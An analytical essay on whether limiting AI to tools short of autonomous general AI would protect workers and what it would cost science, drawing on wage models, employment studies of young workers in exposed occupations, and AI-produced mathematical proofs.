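The economy grows by about 2 percent a year in the first scenario and eventually by 18 percent a year in the two with AGI. Wages stay flat during that rapid growth, so the labour share falls towards zero, as it does in Restrepo's model.

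Full automation makes the collapse in wages permanent. Once machines can do everything, building more of them no longer makes labour scarce, so no amount of investment restores wages. If machines still can't do some tasks, investment can eventually bring wages back up, provided automation is not too fast. With Korinek and Suh's parameters, wages grow in the long run if machines take over less than 18 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, and they grow fastest at 9 percent. Those parameters suit an economy that can grow extraordinarily fast through investment alone, so the figures are no guide to a safe speed for the real one. But they show that wages can grow despite rapid automation, as long as it is never complete.

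Wages could turn out lower or higher under other assumptions. If a tenth of income goes to the owners of a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual and later fall to the return on capital. If machines also do research, technology may improve fast enough to raise wages again after they collapse. Korinek and Suh find both effects plausible but do not combine them in one model.

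The wage collapse in their model is consistent with Restrepo's floor. Full automation returns wages to what people would earn with the same technology but no machines. Workers lose only the extra pay they got because labor was scarce relative to capital, but in a rich country that may be most of their pay.

### Partial automation by 2030

The most detailed recent estimates concern AI that falls well short of doing every job. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model the American economy up to 2030. They wrote the paper for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, where Korinek now works. In their model, AI affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62 percent of workers. Each task goes to the worker or the machine, whichever is cheaper. They present three scenarios and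 don't assign probabilities to them.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Part of this that AI does without a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Wages in cognitive jobs compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
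| Wages in other jobs compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

If the labour share falls from 60 to 45 percent, GDP has to be a third larger (60 ÷ 45 = 1.33) for workers as a group to earn the same. In the extreme scenario, GDP is 32 percent larger than it would be without AI, so workers' total earnings are almost exactly the same. Nearly the whole gain goes to the owners of capital, whose income is 81 percent higher. The average wage is 9.7 percent higher, but it covers only people with jobs, and about 8 percent fewer people have one.

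Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the labour share in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries is above the level that would maximise wages, so further automation should raise them. They attribute 16 percent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the fall in the labour share. These findings fit the early stage of Korinek and Suh's model, when automation still raises wages. They are less reassuring if the labour share falls by 15 percentage points in a few years, because investment would have much less time to catch up.

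In the extreme scenario, the average wage depends heavily on the speed of investment. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for each 1 percent rise in the return on capital. If it grew by only 1 percent, the average wage would be 9 percent lower than without AI. If investors supplied as much capital as firms wanted at the usual return, the average wage would be 30 percent higher than without AI. The unemployment figure also depends heavily on how quickly pay adjusts. If wages in cognitive jobs could fall freely, unemployment among cognitive workers would be under 3 percent, but their wages would be 42 percent lower.

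None of this requires AGI. Even in the extreme scenario, machines do only about half of today's cognitive work, and many specialised agents might manage that without any of them being general. A ban on general systems alone could therefore leave cognitive workers exposed to most of this disruption. They would be better protected if the ban also kept people involved in each task. Korinek and colleagues base the modest scenario's 50 percent automation on how people use chatbots today, while the extreme scenario's 90 percent describes a world in which agents are the norm. But both figures are assumptions, and the extreme scenario also has more capable AI, wider use and no new tasks for people, so we can't tell from it how much of the harm comes from autonomy alone.

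AI has had only muted effects on the labour market so far, which fits both the modest scenario and the early stages of the extreme one. Korinek told Axios (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026) that the next year or two would show how quickly AI's capabilities, use and productivity gains are growing.

### Work that might stay human

In the 2030 scenarios, workers can still move into physical jobs. Wages outside the cognitive occupations rise by a third in the extreme scenario because labour there becomes scarce relative to everything else. But the model leaves out advances in robotics, so it assumes that these jobs are not automated. This is largely why Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030. If capable robots arrive later than capable software, an office worker may have time to retrain as an electrician, but that job will still face the wage ceiling once a robot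 can do it cheaply.

The ceiling also applies only if customers do not care who does the work, and sometimes they do care. Computers have beaten the best chess players for decades, but people still prefer to watch humans play. A dying patient may want the company of someone who can feel sympathy, even if a machine can imitate it well.

Such preferences could keep wages growing with the economy. If people always spent a tenth of their income on services that only humans could provide, workers would always receive about a tenth of national income. But if their share started at 60 percent, the economy would have to grow to six times its original size before their total pay returned to its original level. Their pay would also depend heavily on the tastes of the machines' owners, who would have most of the money to spend. Some of this work also employs very few people. For example, hardly any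 of the millions who play chess make a living from being watched.

Restrepo doubts that people would still prefer human workers if machines were much better. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly and is available at any hour, and asks whether the patient would still insist on a human. He allows that making up for the missing human touch might take so much compute that people would keep some of this work. Many patients would probably accept the machine if it were clearly better and cheaper. People who want company, or a human opponent at chess, are harder to persuade because the person is part of what they want.

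Some moral objections to automation can protect jobs too. Someone who wants human judges because they are fairer has no reason to object to a fairer machine, but someone who thinks only a person should send another person to prison will object however good the machine becomes. The law can enforce either view, but voters who mainly care about results may stop tolerating human judges' errors.

Korinek and Suh call work that society reserves for people "nostalgic jobs", and find that enough of them could keep wages rising even after machines can do everything. Forgoing AGI would apply the same idea to much more of the economy. Korinek and Suh also calculate what a government would do if its only aim were the fastest long-run wage growth. In the scenario where AGI arrives after 20 years, it would leave automation unrestricted for the first 14 years and then slow it down, so that some tasks always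 remained for people and wages kept growing instead of collapsing.

This supports Aguirre's claim that stopping short of AGI would help workers, but it weakens his claim that society would lose little. The lost output is small at first, but it grows until the economy produces only a tiny fraction of what full automation would have allowed.

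## Has AI so far helped workers or replaced them?

AI has made many workers more productive, often with the largest gains for the least experienced, and it has not caused widespread job losses. In the United States, however, employers have been hiring fewer young people into occupations where AI can do most of the tasks. Economists disagree about how much of that decline AI has caused. The answer matters for Aguirre's premise that tools complement workers, because for most of this period people used AI mainly through chatbots, which count as tools.

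### Who gains from working with AI

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), the best-known field study, followed 5,172 customer-support agents, some of whom got an AI assistant earlier than others. With the assistant, agents resolved 15 percent more issues an hour on average. The 2023 version put the gain for novices and low-skilled agents at 34 percent. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and better at the job, while the best agents got slightly faster and slightly worse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the assistant passed on the best agents' habits to everyone else.

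A randomised experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba had similar results. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied customer service agents who handle complaints on its shopping platform Taobao, often in several chats at once. An AI assistant drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat, which the agent could use, change or ignore. Chats got shorter and customers gave higher ratings, but how often they came back with the same problem within three days did not change significantly. Some of the gain was therefore in how customers felt about the service rather than in whether their problems stayed solved.

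The weakest agents at Taobao gained most from the AI, but the top fifth got lower ratings and more of their customers got in touch again. Ni and colleagues suspect that the AI disrupted the top agents' routine, because those who used it spent longer away on other chats and replied more slowly. Too much trust in the AI probably wasn't the reason, since the top agents used it less than others did and were more sceptical of it.

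AI can also narrow productivity gaps between people with different levels of education. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and Galiani (2026) gave 1,174 adults a business problem to solve, some with an AI assistant and some without. Everyone did better with AI, and the less educated gained much more. Education still affected how well people did without the assistant and how well they used it.

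But in some experiments, AI has created a new gap between its users. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) had people teach themselves a technical subject with or without a language model. Those with the model did better on average, but neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted who would gain. Gains depended on skill in getting useful answers out of the model and checking them, and people who lacked that skill gained little or even did worse.

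One explanation for the difference, from *Verified, not generated* (2026), is that AI helps weaker workers most when it supplies expertise they lack or when its output is reliably good. It is more likely to widen gaps between workers or do harm when users must judge which answers to accept. In one study, consultants who used AI on a task beyond its abilities were less likely to reach the right answer than consultants without it. As AI becomes more reliable, fewer tasks should pose this problem.

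Most of these tools are what Acemoglu and colleagues call expertise-levelling, so they help newcomers but may make experienced workers' skills less scarce. The experiments measure performance, though, and better performance can lead to more jobs or fewer. If every support agent resolves 15 percent more issues and customers have no more problems than before, a company needs about 13 percent fewer agents (1 ÷ 1.15 = 0.87). Demand for customer support may well stay fixed like this, since people mostly ask for help when something has gone wrong.

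Experiments on people who work with AI also leave out people whose work AI has taken over completely. Taobao's customers talk to a chatbot first and reach a human agent only if it fails. Ni and colleagues measured how an AI assistant affects the remaining agents, but did not set out to measure how many more agents Taobao would employ without the chatbot.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

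The most detailed evidence of displacement comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), first published in August 2025 and updated a year later. *Canaries* uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers each month. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how much language models could help with or take over their tasks, and compares employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, with employment in June 2026.

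Employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. The study's headline figure is that employment in the more exposed occupations ended 19 percent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the less exposed ones. About half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so the figure does not mean that 19 percent of young workers lost their jobs. Total employment in this age group fell by only about 2 percent.

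Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Among young workers, the gap comes from less hiring, since the rate at which they left or lost jobs exposed to AI fell. Base pay has hardly diverged, but the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in the well-paid occupations that AI affects most.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also test whether it matters how people use AI in an occupation. They use data from Anthropic, which classifies conversations with its Claude models as automating a task or augmenting the user. Young people's employment fell in the occupations with the most automating use. In a comparison that accounts for both kinds of use, employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation of extra automation (a typical difference between occupations). The link weakens steadily with age.

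There is no such decline where AI is used to augment workers. This use is associated with slightly higher employment growth for workers over 40, by about 2 percentage points at ages 41 to 49, but has no clear relationship with employment among young workers. This fits the hope that AI can complement people, though so far it seems to complement mainly experienced workers.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is good at codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and written procedures, and worse at the tacit knowledge people pick up through practice. New graduates have mostly codified knowledge. Employment has grown more slowly for young people in occupations that depend on codified knowledge, and faster for experienced workers in occupations that depend on tacit knowledge.

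The timing counts against the claim that tools complement workers. The gap had already reached 15 percent by July 2025. According to Anthropic, most use of Claude in mid-2025 was still conversation between a person and an assistant, although some businesses already ran it with little human involvement. If AI caused the gap, systems that Aguirre would allow probably caused much of it.

### How much of the gap is due to AI?

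Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the gap but do not claim that AI caused it. They can rule out some other explanations fairly well. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and it hardly changes when they account for how sensitive an occupation is to interest rates. Accounting for remote work also makes little difference in their data, but Lambert and Schindler, using online profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work explains much of the link between AI and employment.

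Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, and the pandemic disrupted the schooling of people who recently entered them. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, the gap for young workers is 18 percentage points. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduces it to 9. In another sample, the same adjustment reduces the gap from 19 points to 6, which is too small to distinguish from chance. However, if AI is best at what people learn at university, adjusting for education also removes part of the effect of AI. The true figure could be close to either the adjusted or the unadjusted estimate, or outside that range if other factors matter.

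Some of the decline also came before ChatGPT. Exposed occupations did unusually well for young workers early in the pandemic, gaining about 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020. They have since lost about 30 points. The first 13 had erased the pandemic gain by late 2022, and the other 17 came afterwards, so a return to normal doesn't by itself explain the whole decline.

A bigger worry is that the employment gap between the most and least exposed young workers is much smaller in a national survey. Between 2022 and 2024, it was about 2 percentage points in the American Community Survey, with a margin of error that includes zero, compared with 13 points in the ADP data. ADP's clients in the sample are larger than the average American firm and employ more people in exposed occupations. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and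 Chen, 2026) traces most of the discrepancy to education, health care and public administration, and part of it to recent revisions of the survey.

They have also changed their headline measure. Earlier versions featured an estimate that compared workers within the same firm, which was 13 percent with data up to July 2025. The new version features the simple comparison because it requires fewer modelling choices, and the within-firm results have become more sensitive to such choices. This is reasonable, but the within-firm estimate ruled out more alternative explanations, such as a bad year at firms that happen to employ many young programmers.

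The ADP data are convincing evidence that young workers in exposed occupations have fallen behind at the firms covered, but much weaker evidence that the gap is as large across the country or that AI is the main cause. The best reason to suspect AI is that young workers have fared worst in the occupations where people use AI for automation, a pattern that higher interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce.

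### Why other studies find smaller effects

In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of chatbot use in exposed occupations to official records and found essentially no effect on earnings or hours. In the United States, Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment in the most exposed occupations, although TechInformed reports that they found tentative signs of slower hiring at ages 22 to 25. A review by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) cites Johnston and Makridis, who found that employment grew in sectors more exposed to AI. It also cites Tucker, who found less hiring of early-career workers in exposed industries just after ChatGPT's release, though there were signs that the trend began earlier.

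These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measure different things. A firm can stop recruiting graduates while its existing staff keep their jobs, hours and pay. Unemployment in an occupation is also a poor measure of how people who never got into it are doing. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so a study that averages over all ages could easily miss a large change among them.

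The studies also cover different periods. Johnston and Makridis use data up to 2024, and the ADP gap has widened since then. Denmark differs from the United States in its labour laws and in how quickly its firms adopted AI, so a weak effect there in the early years is limited evidence about American employers in 2026.

Studies also differ in what they compare. Some compare occupations, and others compare firms or workers that use AI with those that don't. Comparisons between firms can mislead, though they seem more direct, because firms choose whether to adopt AI and those that do may already be growing faster. A growing firm may also take customers from rivals that never used AI, and jobs then disappear at those rivals. If firms cut hiring because they expect AI to improve, the effect appears before they adopt any AI.

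### Hiring less without laying people off

Employers' own accounts also indicate reduced hiring, with few layoffs. For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic's economists interviewed people at 58 American companies that use Claude. About two-thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI, while only two companies described someone losing a job because the position had been eliminated, according to Neely (2026), in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*. Most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed. One company cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90 percent after an AI agent began checking documents against its rules.

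The companies mostly valued AI for increasing output rather than for cutting costs, and a smaller number were hiring more because of it. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal 2026) reports that many also cut back on contractors, especially abroad. U.S. payroll records and unemployment figures would miss those losses.

The interviewees were Anthropic's customers speaking to Anthropic, and its economists chose them for variety, so the proportions do not apply to companies in general. The interviews are more useful for showing how a company can use AI to help its current staff and also in place of future hires. An analyst with a good AI assistant gets more done, is worth more to the company and keeps the job. A study of whether that analyst benefits would not count the person the company would otherwise have hired next.

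This could eventually hurt experienced workers too, because entry-level jobs give people the experience that may protect them from AI. One company decided it could do without junior analysts because executives could now use AI to query its databases themselves. Neely points out that junior analysts learn what to question in the results by writing and defending such queries.

### Do people use AI to automate or to augment?

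Anthropic has published figures on this since early 2025 in its Economic Index, which uses Claude to classify samples of Claude's conversations with users. A conversation counts as automation if the user hands over a task with little back-and-forth, or only gives feedback on the result. It counts as augmentation if the user works on a task together with Claude, asks it to explain something, or has it check the user's work.

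The latest edition, from June 2026, compares how much Claude decides for itself in different products, rather than giving a single split between augmentation and automation (Anthropic 2026). For 26 of 31 kinds of output, people leave more to Claude's judgement in Claude Code, an agent built mainly for programming, than in the more conversational chat and Cowork. To produce a blog post, people typically go through 13 rounds of conversation in chat or Cowork but give Claude Code a single prompt. The difference remains when the products run the same model, so product design affects how much people delegate.

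PPC Land reports that augmentation made up 53 percent of chat conversations in February 2026, the most recent month with an overall split, up from 52 percent in November 2025. Anthropic (2026) published the February data in the March edition of its index, which also describes a sharp fall in automation among businesses and developers that connect Claude to their own software through its API. Some of this apparent fall may come from how the index counts tasks. Claude Code, which accounts for a growing share of API traffic, splits one job into many smaller requests, and the index counts these as separate tasks.

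In August 2025 the difference between chat and business use was much clearer. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) classified 77 percent of API transcripts as automation and 12 percent as augmentation, while chat was split almost evenly between the two. The share of chat conversations in which people handed over a complete task had risen from 27 to 39 percent in eight months.

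These figures support the case for tools in one respect, since about half of what people do with a general chatbot is collaborative, even though they could delegate more. But API use is highly automated, as one would expect when companies build AI into software that may run with no one present to collaborate. If most economic use eventually runs through such systems, the chat figures will be a poor guide to it.

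The labels also describe conversations rather than effects on jobs, and augmenting one worker can still lead to another losing a job. Appel and colleagues point out that the rise in delegation is similarly ambiguous. More workers may be at risk of displacement if better models caused it, but if people were learning to use AI better, those who adapt well may earn more.

Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 users to their conversations and found that those who delegated more to Claude were more likely to expect AI to improve their pay and their chances of finding a new job. They may well be right about themselves, but the survey covers regular Claude users, about 30 percent of whom work in computing and mathematics. Only a tenth of respondents thought they were likely to lose their own job in the next year, but over a third saw a more than 60 percent chance that a junior colleague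 would lose theirs.

### What workers want AI to do

Workers favor automating some of their tasks. Between January and May 2025, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 of the tasks they do on a computer. For each task, workers rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted AI to do it for them completely. The average rating was above 3 for 46.1 percent of tasks, even after the survey had prompted workers to think about job security and whether they enjoyed the work. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work.

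Most of these preferences were mild. Only about 7 percent of tasks scored 4 or more, and 6 percent scored 2 or less. Workers wanted to be rid of particular chores, and the reason they gave makes sense only if their employer still wants them for the rest of the job. The employer may still want them if AI takes over a fifth of their tasks, but that is much less likely if it takes over four-fifths.

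Shao and colleagues also found that an equal partnership between worker and AI was the most common preference in 45.2 percent of occupations. But they asked how much collaboration a task would need to be done effectively. A worker who answered "a lot" might want to stay involved, or might just doubt that the AI could manage alone. Workers with such doubts might answer differently after seeing a better system.

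Shao and colleagues matched work tasks to start-ups funded by the investment firm Y Combinator, and 41 percent of the matches were with tasks that workers had little desire to automate. This somewhat supports the view that the market won't produce worker-friendly AI by itself. It is weaker evidence that the market will produce harmful AI, because customers may benefit from having a task done more cheaply even if the workers who do it now would like to keep it.

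### Why national figures can't settle the question

The ADP data show no economy-wide job loss. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. This is good evidence against mass displacement so far, but young workers could still have been seriously harmed. Young workers in the two most exposed groups made up less than 6 percent of the workforce in the sample, so a 19 percent shortfall in their employment would reduce total employment by only about 1 percent.

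Measures of adoption are not much help either. In 2025, 40 percent of American employees said they used AI at work, twice the share in 2023, according to a Gallup survey that Appel and colleagues cite. But that figure includes both people who occasionally ask a chatbot to tidy up an email and people who supervise a dozen agents. Similarly, a company that has barely changed and one that has stopped recruiting can both count as adopters.

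Productivity growth is too erratic to reveal an effect of the size the experiments suggest. If AI made workers 15 percent faster, as in the customer-support study, at a tenth of all the work in the economy, output per hour would rise by about 1.3 percent. Spread over three years, that is about 0.4 percent a year, which is less than productivity growth often varies from year to year for other reasons. Building data centres also adds to economic output before the AI in them makes anyone else more productive.

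Changes in the labour share are also hard to attribute to AI. The share was already falling in the United States before today's chatbots existed, and it also moves with profits, the business cycle and the mix of industries. A further fall in 2026 would be consistent with AI replacing workers, but also with the older trend. To attribute the fall to AI, economists would need to show that the labour share fell more in the industries and firms that used AI heavily, and that it wasn't already falling faster there.

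### More capable systems

The evidence gives limited support to the premise that tools complement workers. AI assistants have made many people better at their jobs, and there has been no broad fall in employment or base pay. Hiring rates in the ADP data have fallen at all ages since 2022, but they fell in the occupations least exposed to AI as well as the most exposed, which suggests that much of the general decline has other causes. However, the gains from AI have so far been mostly in output, with little sign of higher base pay, and AI may already be reducing the hiring of young people in exposed occupations. The evidence cannot show whether people who benefit from today's AI would also benefit from AI that could do more of their work.

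The economist Jason Furman believes that current AI could do 95 percent of his work as a junior member of the White House Council of Economic Advisers in the 1990s, which was mostly analysis and writing (*AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, 2026). It could not do his later job as the council's chair, which he spent in meetings, briefing the president and testifying to Congress. A better research assistant would have made him more effective as chair but mostly unnecessary as a junior. He adds that some senior economists are also at risk because they too spend their days on analysis.

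Anthropic's own workforce shows how work changes as AI systems improve. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's AI agents worked six hours in interactive sessions for every hour its employees worked. The company was producing more code per person and closing more sales per salesperson, while junior positions made up a smaller share of its technical hiring. Even employees outside technical roles would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Human attention has therefore become the bottleneck, and hiring managers put more weight on judgement and less on technical expertise.

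People at Anthropic still complement AI in this arrangement, and those with good judgement may be worth more than ever. But their attention is scarce partly because someone has to direct the agents and check their work. If agents needed less checking, each employee could at first run more of them, which could make that employee even more productive. If agents could also decide what was worth doing, and could be trusted to do it, they would not need an employee.

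## How much scientific progress depends on autonomous AI?

In mathematics, AI systems working largely alone produced results in 2026 that people had sought for decades. In biology and medicine, the clearest successes have come from narrow tools, and slow experiments and trials limit how much autonomous AI could add. A society that kept only tools would therefore probably lose much more progress in mathematics than in medicine, though even a modest delay to new medicines would lead to more deaths.

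### What narrow tools have done

The best example for Aguirre's side is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds up, and its shape largely determines what it does in the body. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold 2, the 2021 version, compares a protein with related proteins in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. AlphaFold uses these clues, along with patterns in known structures, to calculate where the atoms should be, and it attaches a confidence score to each part of its prediction. DeepMind has published more than 200 million predicted structures, roughly a thousand times as many as biologists had found by experiment.

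AlphaFold is superhuman at one task but has very little generality and practically no autonomy. Biologists decide which proteins matter and what to do with the predictions.

AlphaFold 2 also seems to have increased experimental work. The Innovation Growth Lab, which studies innovation policy, estimated in 2025 that researchers who used it submitted over 40 percent more new experimental protein structures. One likely reason is that a predicted shape helps biologists interpret ambiguous measurements. But labs that adopt a new tool early are often more productive anyway, and it is hard to fully correct for that difference. Developing a medicine also takes much more work after a structure is known.

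A 2024 study by Aidan Toner-Rodgers of MIT seemed to offer stronger evidence for tools, but it should carry no weight. It reported large gains for materials scientists who used an AI tool. MIT has since said it has no confidence in the data, according to an editor's note in Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025).

AI tools may also help scientists more than they help science as a whole. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found that the tools increase individual scientists' impact but narrow the range of what scientists study as a group. A tool like AlphaFold is most useful for questions that already have plenty of data, so it may draw many researchers to the same questions.

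Some narrow tools are already in practical use. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running AIFS, a forecasting system trained on decades of past weather. The centre reported that AIFS beat the centre's physics-based models on many measures, by up to 20 percent, and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast.

The company Insilico used AI to choose a protein to target in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a deadly scarring of the lungs, and to design a drug against that protein. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (2025) reports a trial of the drug in 71 patients. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air on average, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The result is promising but far from conclusive, because each group had fewer than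 20 patients. A larger trial takes years, even if AI designs the drug quickly.

Scientists also combine narrow systems with general chatbots. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, counted more than 2,600 specialised models and found that they complement chatbots. Scientists use chatbots for analysis, coding and writing, and specialised models for predictions in their own field.

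Most of this work stays under human direction. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. When these scientists develop a specific research question, they typically supply the idea and ask the AI to refine or evaluate it. They ask for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request needs more expertise. This is close to the use of AI that *Keep the Future Human* supports when it says society does not need "a server farm full of a million digital geniuses".

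### Proofs by AI working alone

Mathematics is the best field for testing that claim. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* reports that AI systems had made significant autonomous contributions to mathematical research by July 2026. In August, OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems, which an internal model had found using roughly $2,000 worth of tokens at the company's prices. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes how people then turned the arguments into papers with the model's help, and how the model rewrote each argument in Lean, a language that lets a computer check a proof.

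OpenAI's next release, on 6 October, was far larger, with 722 manuscripts containing results on 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, so the model produced results on about 9 percent of them. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) says that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, and OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that many of the proofs come with a Lean version. The company withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument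 in one and a construction that the other two relied on.

This work needed great ability and some autonomy, but little generality, because the task was always mathematical. It also resembles Aguirre's oracle, since a person asked a question, the model produced a proof, and people decided what to do with it. A tools-only rule would allow this if it were based on how people use a system, but might forbid it if it were based on what the system could do, because someone could run the same model as an agent on other kinds of work.

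In November the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. The theorem means that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that the company's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. The proof has a Lean certificate, and Scott Aaronson, one of the two computer scientists the conjecture is named after, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts have gone through and understood it.

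A run of several days requires more autonomy than a three-hour one, because the system has to abandon failed approaches and choose new ones by itself. But it only chooses which argument to try next. If the system has no internet access and can only output a file for a proof checker to accept or reject, the guaranteed limits Aguirre asks for would be comparatively easy to provide. He could therefore allow such a run, but he would have to accept days of unsupervised work by a very capable model.

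Axiom Math's project fits his rule best. The company produced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), Axiom Math says that dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, did the job in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. Nobody could follow the work at that pace, about 625 pages a day, but people only need to check that the definitions and the final theorem match what mathematicians mean by them. The proof checker verifies everything in between.

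The agents needed autonomy and considerable skill, but they did not need abilities outside mathematics and programming, and they worked from a proof that people had already written. This arrangement resembles the monitored combinations of AI and ordinary software that Aguirre favours.

### What autonomy added

Mathematicians might have reached many of the October results by using the same model as a tool. If each of the 4,000 attempts had taken one mathematician a week with the model, the work would have occupied one person for about 80 years, or a hundred people for roughly ten months. More than nine in ten of those weeks would have produced nothing, so it would have been hard to find a hundred mathematicians willing to do this. When a model works autonomously, failed attempts take little of mathematicians' time, which matters a great deal in a field where most attempts fail.

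How much these results count against Aguirre therefore depends on how "tool" is defined. If a tool can work alone on a proof for three days, then tools can do excellent mathematics. If a person has to take part throughout, a tools-only rule would have slowed much of the year's progress in mathematics. A model trained only on mathematics might make such progress without being AGI, since it could be autonomous and brilliant without being general. But the October results and the Aaronson-Ambainis proof came from AI companies' frontier models, and it isn't clear that a purely mathematical model could have matched them.

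Checking a proof is also easier than understanding it. On 26 October OpenAI announced further results, including one on the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room one needs to turn a needle, and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a common assumption about how hard certain problems are for computers. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls such manuscripts "raw research data" and says the company asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them. Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026) reports that mathematicians advising OpenAI had already described the earlier release as "the beginning, not the completion".

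If the purpose of mathematics is for people to understand it, the time they need to understand new proofs will soon limit progress, and finding proofs faster will add less and less. This limit matters much less if the purpose is to have true theorems that engineers or other AI systems can use.

### More ideas than scientists can test

In most sciences, a computer can't check the answer. Codreanu and colleagues also surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. They put most of that time back into research. But 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 percent said it had shrunk. About 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as physical experiments or data collection.

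In Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Codreanu says that 89 percent of scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of that time checking its output, and 46 percent spend more than a quarter. A scientist who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of them on checks is left with a little over five. These are the scientists' own estimates, and Hall notes that the study recruited them through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. A growing backlog of untested hypotheses is also not necessarily bad, because a lab that can test only ten can choose the best from a hundred plausible ones.

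Giving AI more autonomy in the early stages of research could lengthen the backlog of untested hypotheses. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Science Blog to Showcase AI-Driven Discoveries* (2026) reports on a project by OpenAI, PerturbAI and Scripps Research in which thousands of agents analysed existing data from millions of mouse brain cells in 32 minutes. The agents connected the effects of disrupting genes with the scientific literature and identified possible biological mechanisms. Scientists still have to test those mechanisms, which will take far longer than the analysis did.

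### Why speeding up one stage is not enough

Suppose a new medicine takes 12 years to develop, four for the research that leads to a drug and eight for trials and approval. If AI makes the research ten times faster, the total falls to 8.4 years, and even instant research would only reduce it to eight.

The general formula, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law, applies to any project whose stages follow one another. If AI speeds up a fraction *p* of the work by a factor of *s*, then

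overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

| | Share AI can speed up | AI twice as fast | AI ten times as fast | AI instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New medicine | 33% | 1.2× | 1.4× | 1.5× |
| Laboratory science | 60% | 1.4× | 2.2× | 2.5× |
| Mathematics | 95% | 1.9× | 6.9× | 20× |

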